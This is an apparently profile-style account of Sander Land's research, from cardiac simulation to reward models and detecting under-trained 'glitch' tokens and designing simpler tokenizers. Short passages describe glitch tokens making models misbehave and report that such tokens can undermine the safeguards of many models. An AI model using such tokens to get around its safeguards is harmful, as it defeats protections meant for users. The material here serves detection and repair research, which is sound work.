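# Sander Land: Career and Research on Tokenizers and Reward Models

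## Career: from heart models to language models

Sander Land is a machine-learning researcher who studies tokenizers and reward models. A tokenizer cuts text into the units that a language model reads. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which shapes what the model learns to write. Land's papers from 2011 to 2017 are about simulating the heart. In November 2022 he joined Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. By June 2026 he was publishing papers as a researcher at Writer, Inc., which also builds language models for businesses.

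All text given to a language model passes through its tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists the model's cost in different languages, the computing it needs per reply, its spelling and its arithmetic among the properties that depend on the tokenizer. The paper cites Land for his work on tokens that hardly appeared in a model's training, and again among studies where a standard measure of text prediction disagreed with scores on actual tasks. Reward models have similarly broad effects. If a reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a plain correct one, training against it will tend to produce a confidently wrong model.

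### The vocabulary

A token is a piece of text that the model handles as one unit. "Spaceship" might be a single token, or it might be two, "space" and "ship". The tokenizer splits the text and gives each token a number, such as 4512 for "space" and 980 for "ship". The model uses that number to look up a row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of learned numbers, often thousands of them, and it is the only information the model gets about the token. The embeddings for "ship" and "boat" usually end up similar because the words appear in similar contexts.

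Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. On a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might merge "l" with "o" and then "lo" with "w". Because BPE chooses merges only by frequency, the results can look odd. *MinGram* (Land, 2026) gives the example of "spaceship", which BPE cuts into "sp", "aces" and "hip".

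After its main training run, a language model only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question. Post-training then teaches it to answer "Paris". Much of the post-training data consists of preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. If the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary, the "chosen" answer might be one sentence long and the "rejected" answer a full page.

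A reward model learns from such pairs to give any answer a single score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe, which goes back to a 1952 model of preferences by Bradley and Terry. If two answers get the scores a and b, the estimated probability that the first is the better one is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Only the gap between the scores matters. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being the better one, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. Training lowers log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher and keeps growing as the rejected answer's lead increases. The trained reward model can supply the target for further training of the language model or pick the best of several drafts.

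### Groningen, Oxford and King's College London

Land studied at the University of Groningen from 2004 to 2009 and earned bachelor's degrees in computing science and mathematics and a master's in computing science. His University of Oxford student page, *Sander Land*, also describes his projects from those years. He added an atmosphere to a model of ocean flow, tested a family of image-classification methods, and worked on a system for retrieving pictures of skin conditions by their content.

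At Oxford he joined the Computational Biology group, and in 2013 he completed a D.Phil. in computer science. His thesis, *An integrative framework for computational modelling of cardiac electromechanics in the mouse* (2013), is about simulating the electrical signal that triggers a heartbeat and the contraction that follows. It combines a modified Newton method with a predictor for the next solution, which cut the computing time for mechanics problems by 98%. It also applies the model to mice without a working Serca2 gene, whose heart cells regulate calcium badly. The simulation showed that calcium levels measured earlier in single cells could not account for how much blood these hearts pumped. That mismatch prompted new experiments, which suggested that adrenaline-type signalling was an important factor in how the heart failure progressed.

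The University of Oxford publication list has six papers from this period. One of them, from 2011, compares simulators of the heart's electrical activity by giving many groups the same problem. Land later led a study of the same design for mechanics, *Verification of cardiac mechanics software* (Land, Gurev and colleagues, 2015). Many groups had written their own heart simulators, and regulators would soon care whether the programs were right. But most textbook problems with exact solutions assume a material that behaves the same in every direction and does not contract by itself, unlike heart muscle, which has fibres and contracts.

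So the study defined three problems precisely enough for anyone to reproduce:

- a small beam, 10 mm long, that bends under pressure on its underside;
- a hollow, cut-off ellipsoid, roughly the shape of the left ventricle, that inflates under a pressure of 10 kPa;
- the same ellipsoid with fibres whose angle turns through 180 degrees across the wall, contracting actively while under pressure.

The ellipsoid was reused so that a group could get inflation right before adding fibres and contraction, which makes bugs easier to find. Eleven groups submitted solutions, which typically differed by about 0.5% at higher resolution.

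Such agreement is good evidence that the programs solve the equations correctly. It doesn't show whether the equations describe a real heart, a separate question that the study calls validation. The programs could also share some errors, since all eleven groups chose finite-element methods, although the rules allowed others. *Sequential Coupling Shows Minor Effects of Fluid Dynamics on Myocardial Deformation*, a 2021 whole-heart study, cites the benchmark as verification of its mechanics solver. Land has since returned to the idea of using many independent systems to check one another. The abstract of his 2026 benchmark audit, on the ACL Anthology's author page *Sander Land*, describes a method that uses results from 114 models to find questions with wrong official answers.

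His best-known cardiac work is probably the model in Land, Park-Holohan and colleagues (2017), *A model of cardiac contraction based on novel measurements of tension development*. Earlier models of how heart cells generate force relied on animal data, and many of the measurements were taken well below body temperature. This team took cells from unused donor hearts, stripped their membranes with detergent so that the surrounding solution set the calcium level, and glued each cell between a force sensor and a motor. They measured force at 37°C while changing the calcium concentration and the cell's length. The cells were more fragile at 37°C than at the 15°C used in the group's previous work, so the team stretched them over 10 milliseconds instead of 2.

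In the model, calcium binds to the protein troponin, which lets another protein, tropomyosin, move off the sites it was blocking. Myosin heads then attach to those sites and pull. Land and his co-authors described this with a small set of ordinary differential equations, because a larger system would have been too slow inside a simulation of a whole heart. They fitted the model in stages, beginning with the passive elasticity of a resting cell and ending with two beating ventricles. They had to change the calcium sensitivity and the rates at which myosin attaches and detaches along the way, and they concluded that stripped and intact cells cycle at different speeds.

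The data set was small, with seven cells for the passive measurements and five to eleven recordings for each size of stretch. The team also tuned the final version to give a healthy ejection fraction (the share of blood a ventricle pumps out per beat), so a realistic ejection fraction is not independent support for the model. Other researchers still adopted it. *Mathematical modeling of active contraction of the human cardiac myocyte* (2023), a review, calls it "the Land model", and *Electromechanical modelling and simulation of human‐induced pluripotent stem cell‐derived cardiomyocytes* (2026) uses it in place of an older model built on rat and rabbit data.

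### Industry and a Go program

The Sander Land who wrote these papers is also the language-model researcher. The profile *Sander Land* on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists the same Groningen and Oxford education for the "AI Researcher" at Writer, along with a research post at King's College London, the affiliation on both the 2015 and 2017 papers.

That profile is the only source for the next few years, and it gives no dates. It lists three jobs after King's: senior engineer at Samsung Electronics, working on heart-health applications; leader of the "contextualization" team at Cognite AS, an industrial-software company; and principal machine learning engineer and team lead at Chatdesk, where he worked on language models for customer service. He presumably held them between the 2017 paper and his start at Cohere. It is plausible that he moved away from cardiology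 through Samsung and into language through Chatdesk, but no first-hand source confirms the titles.

Land wrote KaTrain, a free program for learning the board game Go. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates its code repository to 9 December 2019. KaTrain runs on KataGo, an open-source Go engine that plays above professional level. According to an early version of its PyPI page, the original idea was to give immediate feedback on the many large mistakes that ordinary players make. The program estimates how many points each move lost and marks the move with a coloured dot. The dot's colour shows how large the mistake was, and its size shows whether the opponent punished it. In a teaching game, KaTrain automatically takes back the player's bad moves.

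A beginner has no chance against an engine that strong, so much of KaTrain's design is about weakening it in a believable way. One method, according to the current PyPI description of *KaTrain*, is to pick some moves at random and play the best of them, so the engine ignores part of the board each turn. A refined version, calibrated against other Go programs, aims to play consistently at a chosen rank from opening to endgame.

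The repository had 1,835 stars on GitHub by spring 2025. NewReleases' *KaTrain v1.20.0* describes a 2026 update with a newer engine and several fixes. Land's PyPI account has five other packages. Most are small tools, but grouphug is a library for training a language model on several tasks at once.

### Cohere, Writer and the Ai2 question

Land joined Cohere in November 2022 as a staff machine learning engineer, according to an older profile at The Org. His speaker biography for *Terrible tokenizer troubles in large language models*, a talk at PyData Amsterdam in September 2024, lists his areas as post-training, reward modelling and model evaluation. The newer profile at The Org also credits him with developing an evaluation framework and leading the reward-modelling work. The biography supports his involvement in these areas, but The Org is the only source for his leading role.

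Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model with 111 billion parameters, describes what that work involved at the company. Land's Hugging Face profile lists the report among his papers, but it names its very large group of authors in a single alphabetical list, so his own share is unknown. For instruction-following, annotators rated two answers to each prompt and rewrote the better one if it still fell short. Answers with different ratings became preference pairs, which Cohere used to train both Command A and the reward model.

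Cohere found that reward models memorise their data, and that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same examples. The team therefore trained the model in two stages. The first used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of existing reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with graded labels and much smaller batches. Some of these labels reflected how strongly people had preferred one answer, some came from groups of models, and "gold-standard" pairs got a fixed value of 0.999, or 0.5 where the two answers tied. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Malik and colleagues later found that more than one pass can help, so a single pass may not always be best.

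Land's connection with Ai2 is through its RewardBench test. In early 2025 he took part in a Hugging Face discussion titled "High disagreement samples" on a cleaned-up preview of the RewardBench data. In June he co-authored RewardBench 2. The other six authors have an Ai2 affiliation, while Land is listed only under Cohere. Researchers at different institutions often write papers together, so his co-authorship is not evidence that he worked at Ai2. Ai2 is not among his Hugging Face memberships, which are Writer, a tokenizer-evaluation group and Cohere's community group, or among the employers The Org lists for him.

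Land moved to Writer sometime between June 2025, when RewardBench 2 came out, and June 2026, when he published *MinGram* as its sole author with a Writer affiliation. The Org and Hugging Face also list him at Writer, and there is no sign that he has changed employers since.

Land's profiles, abstracts and conference notices contain no stated position on AI risk or governance. When he mentions safety, he means models that fail on particular inputs. In the abstract of their 2024 token study, he and Max Bartolo present their findings as helping "the efficiency and safety of language models". His PyData Amsterdam talk covered the same research for people who had only used chatbots. He promised to show them how to break even the most advanced models, and set aside ten minutes for a "zoo of bugs" and the last five for ways to avoid the worst of them.

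## Detecting under-trained tokens

Land's Amsterdam talk drew on *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens he wrote with Max Bartolo, a colleague at Cohere. The two also worked together on a paper about preference training. They posted the token study in May 2024, and it appeared that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

Land and Bartolo study what they call under-trained tokens. Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's training text, it gets a token and an embedding that the model never learns to use. Such tokens are popularly called "glitch tokens" because a model given one may answer as if the user had typed something else.

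### SolidGoldMagikarp

The title refers to "_SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. (The underscore stands for a space.) Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* how they found it by accident. They had grouped the embeddings of GPT models into clusters, and the same few odd strings kept appearing among the tokens nearest to the cluster centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it answered "182".

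They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that looked suspicious, which left 374. They judged 133 of these truly weird and the other 241 merely confusing, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT "corrected" to "website". They suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the tokenizer's text came from a broad scrape of the web, while OpenAI had selected the model's training text more carefully. Reddit threads, game logs and the back ends of online shops may have been in the tokenizer's text but not the model's.

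The discovery and the basic explanation were already a year old when Land and Bartolo published. Li et al. (2024) had also automated the search a month earlier. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, they analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built a detector that looks for clusters of them among the embeddings. Land and Bartolo added a method that takes little compute to rank a whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to be under-trained, and they checked the ranking on a model with known training data.

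### From the vocabulary to a list of suspects

Land and Bartolo's method begins with only the tokenizer, which they use to turn each token into text and encode that text again. If the result differs from the original token, that token is "unreachable", meaning no input can produce it. This could happen if someone added "spaceship" to a vocabulary by hand but the tokenizer still always split the word into "space" and "ship". Other tokens have no text of their own. For example, a token may hold just one of the two bytes that represent "é" in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. They set both kinds aside and rank the remaining tokens by an indicator they compute from the model's weights.

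The simpler indicator is the norm, or length, of the token's input embedding. It relies on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token occurs in the training text, its embedding also receives corrections that improve it, but the embedding of a token that never occurs only shrinks. If each step multiplied the weights by 0.9999, an unused embedding would shrink to 37% of its original length after 10,000 steps and to below 1% after 50,000.

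The norm is less reliable in models that use the same embedding table for input and output. These models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each prediction, so training updates the embeddings of even unused tokens. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next and lowers all the others. If h is the model's internal vector at some position and p is the probability of a wrong token, training moves that token's embedding by a small multiple of −p·h. An unused token never comes next, so its embedding only gets updates of this kind. These updates are much the same for all unused tokens, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction.

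For such models, Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused and average their embeddings. Many vocabularies contain suitable ones as padding. GPT-J, for example, has 143 dummy tokens that bring its table up to a convenient size. They then measure the cosine distance between this average, u, and the embedding v of every other token:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Suppose the average is (3, 4). The vector (6, 8) is twice as long but has the same direction, so its distance is 1 − 50/(5 × 10) = 0, and its token is a strong candidate for being under-trained. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to the average, so the top of the fraction is 12 − 12 = 0 and the distance is 1. Its token has probably been trained.

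Because a suspicious embedding doesn't prove that the model mishandles a token, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with several prompts that should make the model repeat the token. If the token's probability stays below 1% on all of them, they count it as confirmed. Testing only 2% saves a lot of computing when a vocabulary has 250,000 entries, but it is worthwhile only if the ranking catches most of the bad tokens.

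### The check on OLMo

To find out, they needed a model whose training data they could inspect. Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models, and researchers there supplied Land and Bartolo with counts of how often each token occurred in the data for OLMo v1.7. (Land was thus in touch with the institute before RewardBench 2.)

For this model they also ran the repetition test on every eligible token, which confirmed 191 of 49,575 as under-trained. Among the 993 tokens (2%) that the indicator ranked most suspicious, the test confirmed 175, or up to 179 with other versions of the indicator. A random sample of that size would have contained about four. The indicator needs no training data, and testing only its top 2% found about 92% of the confirmed tokens.

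That check covers only one model. Land and Bartolo had no token counts for most of the others, so they inferred that tokens were under-trained from their odd weights and the models' failure to repeat them. I think the inference is usually safe, since it is hard to see what else would produce both, but a model could also fail to repeat a token for other reasons.

### How many tokens, and why

*Fishing for Magikarp* compares many models in this way. The vocabulary shares below are calculated from the 2% of the vocabulary that each test covered. They are minimums, because some bad tokens will lie outside that 2%.

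| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Approximate share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 | 993 | 175 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.44% |
| Command R | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was under-trained. Command R, a model from the authors' employer, Cohere, also had under-trained tokens.

One cause is a reused tokenizer, as the top two rows illustrate. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the text they used to train the model. OLMo uses that tokenizer with small changes but was trained on different data, and it has more than 17 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Reusing a tokenizer saves work and makes models easier to compare, but the new model may have tokens for text that never appears in its training data.

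BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones even if they hardly ever occur alone again. In Rumbelow and Watkins's list, for example, "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "cloneembedreportprint" are tokens 30897, 30898 and 30899, and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" comes a few merges later. BPE was evidently assembling one long string from some website, and each stage became a token.

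A single document can create a token too. BPE counts occurrences regardless of source, so a string that one file repeats 50,000 times counts as much as a word that occurs once in each of 50,000 files. If the developers later filter that file out of the model's training data, the model has almost no examples left from which to learn the token.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LiteToken* that about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers are leftover fragments. They calculate how often a token remains in the final tokenized text instead of BPE merging it into a longer token. If "_includ" occurs 500 times by itself and 99,500 times inside longer tokens such as "_include" and "_including", it remains 0.5% of the time. Useful pieces such as "re" have low percentages too, so the researchers also check whether the token always has the same few neighbours.

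That is far more than Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, but a rare leftover fragment can still occur often enough for the model to learn to repeat it. *Pruned BPE* (2026) keeps the merges that BPE learned but leaves rarely used intermediate pieces out of the model's vocabulary. Land's later tokenizer paper, *MinGram*, also counts rare tokens.

### Fixes, advice and limits

Some of the problems were easy to correct once noticed, and other teams made fixes after Land and Bartolo reported their findings. An unreachable token may need only a change to the tokenizer's settings, but an untrained embedding is harder to repair because the fix requires changing the model or keeping the token out of its input.

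To catch problems early, Land and Bartolo advise developers to prepare text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it. They also recommend encoding and decoding the entire vocabulary to find unreachable tokens, and searching for under-trained tokens after a small test run, while the tokenizer is still easy to replace. For single bytes, they recommend either including one token for each of the 256 values or leaving out the 13 that never occur in valid UTF-8.

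They acknowledge that the method has limits. Someone has to choose the reference tokens for the cosine indicator by hand, and a poor choice would distort the ranking. The norm indicator depends on weight decay or something else keeping unused embeddings small. All the models they studied use BPE, so the results may not apply to other kinds of tokenizer.

The method is nonetheless used in practice. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a "Magikarp" check as standard among users of mergekit, a toolkit for combining language models. The check uses versions of both indicators.

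Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can undermine the safeguards of many models, and they reported this to nine providers.

### A rival detector

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for glitch tokens by how the model behaves rather than by what their embeddings look like. It asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. From a starting token, it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

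They compared GlitchMiner with the two 2024 methods on ten models, allowing each method 2,000 candidates per model. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's method 886, and the clustering method of Li et al. only 83. GlitchMiner's average lead of 10.7% over Land and Bartolo's method varied widely between models. On Llama 2 7B, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens and Land and Bartolo's method found 186. On Llama 3.1 8B, Land and Bartolo's method was ahead after 1,000 candidates but behind after 2,000. On Qwen2.5 7B, it led by 1,893 to 1,839, but with so many glitch tokens among the 2,000 candidates, that model is a poor test of which method is better.

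The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Wu and colleagues describe the older method only as a search for small norms. If they also ran it that way on Gemma 2, which shares one embedding table between input and output, they left out the indicator that Land and Bartolo designed for such models. Wu and colleagues also define failure more loosely. They count a token with a 30% probability as a failure if another token has 40%, whereas Land and Bartolo require a probability below 1%. GlitchMiner may therefore be better at finding tokens that cause errors without being better at finding tokens that were absent from training.

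### Newer models

Models released since 2024 still have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* lists those found in about a day of experiments in January 2025. According to Simon Willison's summary, the models interpreted one of them, " Nameeee", sometimes as emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

OpenAI's models are a harder case for the norm indicator. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the embeddings of GPT-oss, which has public weights and the same tokenizer as GPT-5. About 936 tokens had norms of around 2. Nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that don't occur in ordinary text, as Land and Bartolo would predict. But some phrases from Chinese gambling sites had norms above 200, among the highest of all non-English tokens. One of them, roughly "colour entertainment lottery", had a norm of 207.7, and none of five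 OpenAI models could identify and translate it in four attempts. A search for small norms would have ranked it among the tokens least likely to be under-trained. Finke had no firm explanation for the high norms.

GPT-5 also failed to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and instead output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token, but not enough to reproduce it.

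The largest recent count is in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested every token of ten open models and found failure rates of 12% for Qwen3.8 27B, 14% for Gemma 4 31B and nearly 20% for the older Mistral 7B. A model must repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and one mistake is enough to fail, so these rates don't show that the problem has grown twentyfold since 2024. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B version on 15,878, although they share a tokenizer, probably in large part because the larger model is better at spelling and counting. Nobody seems to have published a count for the 2026 models by Land and Bartolo's stricter standard, so it is unclear whether the share of under-trained tokens has gone up or down.

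The evidence for closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite a report about Claude Opus 5 as a current example, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different behavior, in which Claude apparently fills in missing text when a prompt asks it to "see the below" with nothing below it.

Much of the newer work tries to repair glitch tokens. Fan, Li and Li (2026) report that *GlitchCleaner*, which adds a small set of extra weights that switch on for particular inputs, repairs 87% of them on average. It repaired 71% in a broader test by Tang and colleagues, whose own method, GlitchPatch, repaired 85% without changing the model. For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text and substitutes it before the model reads the input.

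They had first tried a simpler method, deleting the BPE merge that creates each bad token. On Qwen3.8 this repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but increased the total number of failures. For example, one deleted merge produced the fragment "rastructure", which BPE needs to build the good token "Infrastructure". The tokenizer then split that word into three pieces, and the model failed the test on it.

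## Building simpler tokenizers

Deleting a bad merge from a finished BPE tokenizer can break good tokens, as happened with "Infrastructure". From 2025 on, Land worked on building a better vocabulary in the first place. He co-wrote one paper on the symbols that BPE starts from, then studied Unigram, an alternative to BPE, in a second paper and in MinGram.

These papers judge tokenizers mainly by compression and morphological alignment. Compression is how few tokens a text needs, which matters because running a model takes more compute as the number of tokens grows. Morphological alignment is how well token boundaries match the meaningful parts of words, as they do in "colour|ed" but not in "col|oured".

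### SCRIPT encoding

Most BPE tokenizers start from UTF-8 bytes. An English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter two and a Chinese character three, so Chinese text starts with about three tokens per character. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025), Land and Catherine Arnett, a researcher at the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, give every character two starting tokens instead. A block token gives the writing system and the broad type of character, such as "Latin letter" or "Cyrillic letter", and an index token gives the position within that block. They split very large blocks, such as the one with 98,687 Chinese characters, and ended up with 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens. BPE then merges these tokens as usual.

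Before BPE starts, tokenizers also cut the text into chunks that no merge may cross, usually with a long search pattern written with English in mind. A rule that separates the 'm in "I'm", for example, also cuts the Scottish Gaelic *s'mhath* ("it's good") in the wrong place. SCRIPT starts a new chunk wherever the writing system or the type of character changes, with a few exceptions, such as letting a single space join the word after it.

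Land and Arnett also add a character-boundary rule, which requires BPE to complete a character before merging it with anything else. Without this rule, BPE can merge a space with the first byte of the next character, and later merges build on that fragment. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer has 874 tokens that mix whole and partial characters, and these can end up under-trained.

The rule works for ordinary bytes too. Land and Arnett trained a tokenizer with 64,000 tokens for each of 12 languages. Byte-level BPE with GPT-4o's search pattern produced an average of 5,193 mixed tokens, and 42,831 for Thai, two-thirds of the vocabulary. The average fell to 183 with the rule and to zero with SCRIPT encoding. The rule also improved compression slightly, because the texts needed fewer tokens.

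The paper's evidence for the encoding itself is weaker. In a large multilingual tokenizer with GPT-4o's search pattern, the 12 languages averaged 0.3765 tokens per character with bytes and 0.3764 with SCRIPT. Chinese had started with more bytes, but this hardly mattered after 256,000 merges. SCRIPT's own chunking rules raised the average to 0.3812, with 6% more tokens for Thai and 4% more for Chinese. Land and Arnett trained no language models and called their evaluation preliminary.

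The encoding has more effect when the vocabulary is small. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026), from Samsung Research, tested SCRIPT with a 32,000-token vocabulary for 101 languages. On the same sentences in 204 languages, SCRIPT averaged 63.8 tokens per sentence, the fewest of five tokenizers, compared with 67.9 for byte-level BPE. Bytes with SCRIPT-style chunking averaged 65.7, so about half the saving came from the chunking. The gains were mostly in South Asian, East Asian and Southeast Asian scripts, while English needed 2.8% more tokens. Kim and Jung's own tokenizer used fewer tokens than SCRIPT in 169 of the languages, but more on average.

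They also trained a small language model with each of five tokenizers and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text. Lower numbers mean better prediction, and the measure can compare models that split text differently. SCRIPT scored lowest, about 3% below byte-level BPE. However, they trained only one model per tokenizer, and SCRIPT discards or normalises some characters, so its score is not strictly comparable.

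### What Unigram training needs

A Unigram tokenizer stores only tokens and their probabilities, with no merges, so it is easy to delete a token and rescale the other probabilities. To split a text, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. Suppose "spaceship" has a probability of one in a million, while "space" and "ship" have one in 500 each. The product for the two pieces is one in 250,000, which is higher, so Unigram uses two tokens even though the vocabulary has a single token for the word.

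Training such a tokenizer is complicated, and the original 2018 description leaves out much of the detail. Land and Pinter (2026), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, set out what SentencePiece, the standard program for it, actually does:

1. It collects a seed vocabulary of up to a million frequent pieces of text.
2. It estimates each token's probability. For every text, it considers all possible splits, weights them by their current probability, and adds up how often each token should occur. These expected counts give the new probabilities. It does this twice.
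3. For each token, it calculates how much less probable the training text would become if the next-best split replaced that token everywhere. It then removes the tokens that matter least, up to a quarter of the vocabulary.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is within 10% of the target size, then drops the least probable tokens.

The training loss measures how improbable the text is under the finished vocabulary, counting all possible splits.

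Land and Pinter, who is at Ben-Gurion University, varied these settings on 300 MB of text in each of six languages. Many made no real difference. Estimating the probabilities once per round worked about as well as doing so five times, and a correction for rare tokens had essentially no effect. The size of the seed vocabulary did matter. A seed ten times the final size was enough, but smaller seeds did markedly worse. SentencePiece's default seed size of one million is only four times the size of a 250,000-token vocabulary. Slower pruning gave a slightly better loss but slightly worse compression, and no setting significantly improved both.

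Their simpler method, flat score pruning, skips the calculation in step 3 and removes the least probable tokens every time. It accepts a slightly worse loss in exchange for better compression. These are the results for vocabularies of 32,768 learned tokens:

| Method | Tokens needed, trained on the same text | Tokens needed, trained on Wikipedia | Word-part boundaries found (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
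| Standard Unigram | 54.0 million | 59.6 million | 0.611 |
| Flat score pruning | 53.7 million | 58.9 million | 0.514 |
| BPE | 53.8 million | 58.8 million | 0.186 |

Flat score pruning saved 0.6% of the tokens in one test and 1.2% in the other. BPE was within about 0.2% of it both times, so compression gives little reason to choose one over the other. The methods differ much more in the last column, the share of boundaries between meaningful word parts where the tokenizer also splits the word. This study didn't include language models either.

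### MinGram

With MinGram, Land replaced the remaining complicated parts of Unigram training:

- **Seed:** MinGram starts from a BPE vocabulary 15% larger than the target, which is about 37,700 tokens for a target of 32,768.
- **Counting:** For each text, it counts only the tokens in one split, the one with the fewest tokens. Two passes are enough.
- **Pruning:** It removes the roughly 4,900 least probable tokens in a single step.

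Several splits often tie for the fewest tokens, and MinGram then takes the most probable of them. Both rules fit into one formula, which it minimises:

cost = number of tokens − δ × (sum of the tokens' log-probabilities).

The constant δ is so small that a gain in probability can never make up for an extra token. Suppose δ is 0.001 and a word has three possible splits. Two of them use two tokens each and have log-probabilities that add up to −14 and −19, so their scores are 2.014 and 2.019. The third uses three tokens and adds up to −12, so its score is 3.012. MinGram picks the split with the lowest score, 2.014. Standard Unigram would pick the three-token split because it has the highest total log-probability.

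Land compared MinGram with several other methods. PathPiece, which also minimises the number of tokens but ignores probability, is a useful contrast.

| Method | Tokens compared with standard Unigram | Morphological alignment | Bits per byte | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinGram | −1.83% | 0.85 | 0.7123 | 9 |
| Standard Unigram | – | 1.50 | 0.7127 | 24 |
| Flat score pruning | −0.96% | 1.07 | 0.7127 | 49 |
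| PathPiece | −2.37% | 0.54 | 0.7131 | 59 |
| BPE | −0.40% | 0.71 | 0.7138 | 172 |

The token counts are averages over English, German, Finnish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The alignment score estimates how well tokens line up with grammatical features. It covers only English, German and Finnish, and it comes from a different test than the boundary scores above.

The tie-break greatly improves alignment without changing the number of tokens. When Land replaced the probabilities with random numbers, the alignment score for English fell from 0.57 to 0.34, the same as PathPiece's. When he made MinGram prefer the least probable split, the score fell to 0.20.

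The last two columns come from small language models trained on 5.86 billion tokens of mostly English text. Land trained 20 for each method, with different random seeds. MinGram beats BPE by only 0.2% in bits per byte, but the results varied so little between random seeds that the difference is very unlikely to be chance. MinGram's rule of using the fewest tokens doesn't seem to be the cause, since standard Unigram training with a seed vocabulary from BPE also reached 0.7123.

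On CORE, a collection of test tasks, MinGram scored 0.2658 and BPE 0.2605. A MinGram variant with more careful pruning scored highest, at 0.2680, but most methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. Land considers these scores too noisy to rank the tokenizers and expects that larger models could change the order.

Rare tokens occur less than once per 10 million tokens of the models' training text. BPE's rare tokens include leftover merge fragments such as " Entreprene", which occurred 16 times. MinGram's rarest token was " propecia", the name of a hair-loss drug, which occurred 188 times. Fewer rare tokens should mean fewer under-trained ones, although Land didn't test whether the models could repeat them. He also used SCRIPT encoding throughout, so it is unclear how much MinGram would help a tokenizer that starts from ordinary bytes.

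### Do better scores mean better models?

A follow-up extends the comparison to two more languages. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, trained models with 298 million parameters on three seeds per tokenizer. With ordinary handling of spaces, MinGram had fewer bits per byte than BPE by 0.2% in English and Russian and by 0.8% in Korean. (Land signed this August 2026 paper from Neko Health, a health company, so he had apparently left Writer by then, although the profiles mentioned earlier still list him there.)

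The follow-up is mainly about duplicate vocabulary entries. Most vocabularies store a common word twice, once with a space in front and once without, and the model learns the two separately. Land and Meister marked the edges of words with a special token so that both forms could share an entry. The simplest version had 1% lower bits per byte than ordinary BPE, even though it fitted about 9% less English text into each token. That improvement is about five times the gain from switching to MinGram. In Korean, the markers made no significant difference.

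They also found that morphological alignment scores depend heavily on the test set-up. In a test that counts whole words as correct, BPE's English score rose from 0.19 to 0.70 when each test word had a space in front, as it usually would in a sentence. BPE's 0.186 in the Unigram study may therefore be largely an artefact of the set-up. MinGram still scored higher than BPE in every version of the test, with scores of 0.81 to 0.70 with the space and 0.38 to 0.13 when whole words were also excluded.

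*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) examined 159 models in nine languages. Arnett is the senior author, so the study is not entirely an outside check on Land's work. Average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points among 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, so the choice of tokenizer clearly mattered. But none of 29 tokenizer measures, including compression and morphological alignment, reliably predicted which model would do better. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, and almost every measure correlated positively with some tasks and negatively with others. Many of the models were small enough to score near chance on several tasks, but leaving those tasks out gave much the same result.

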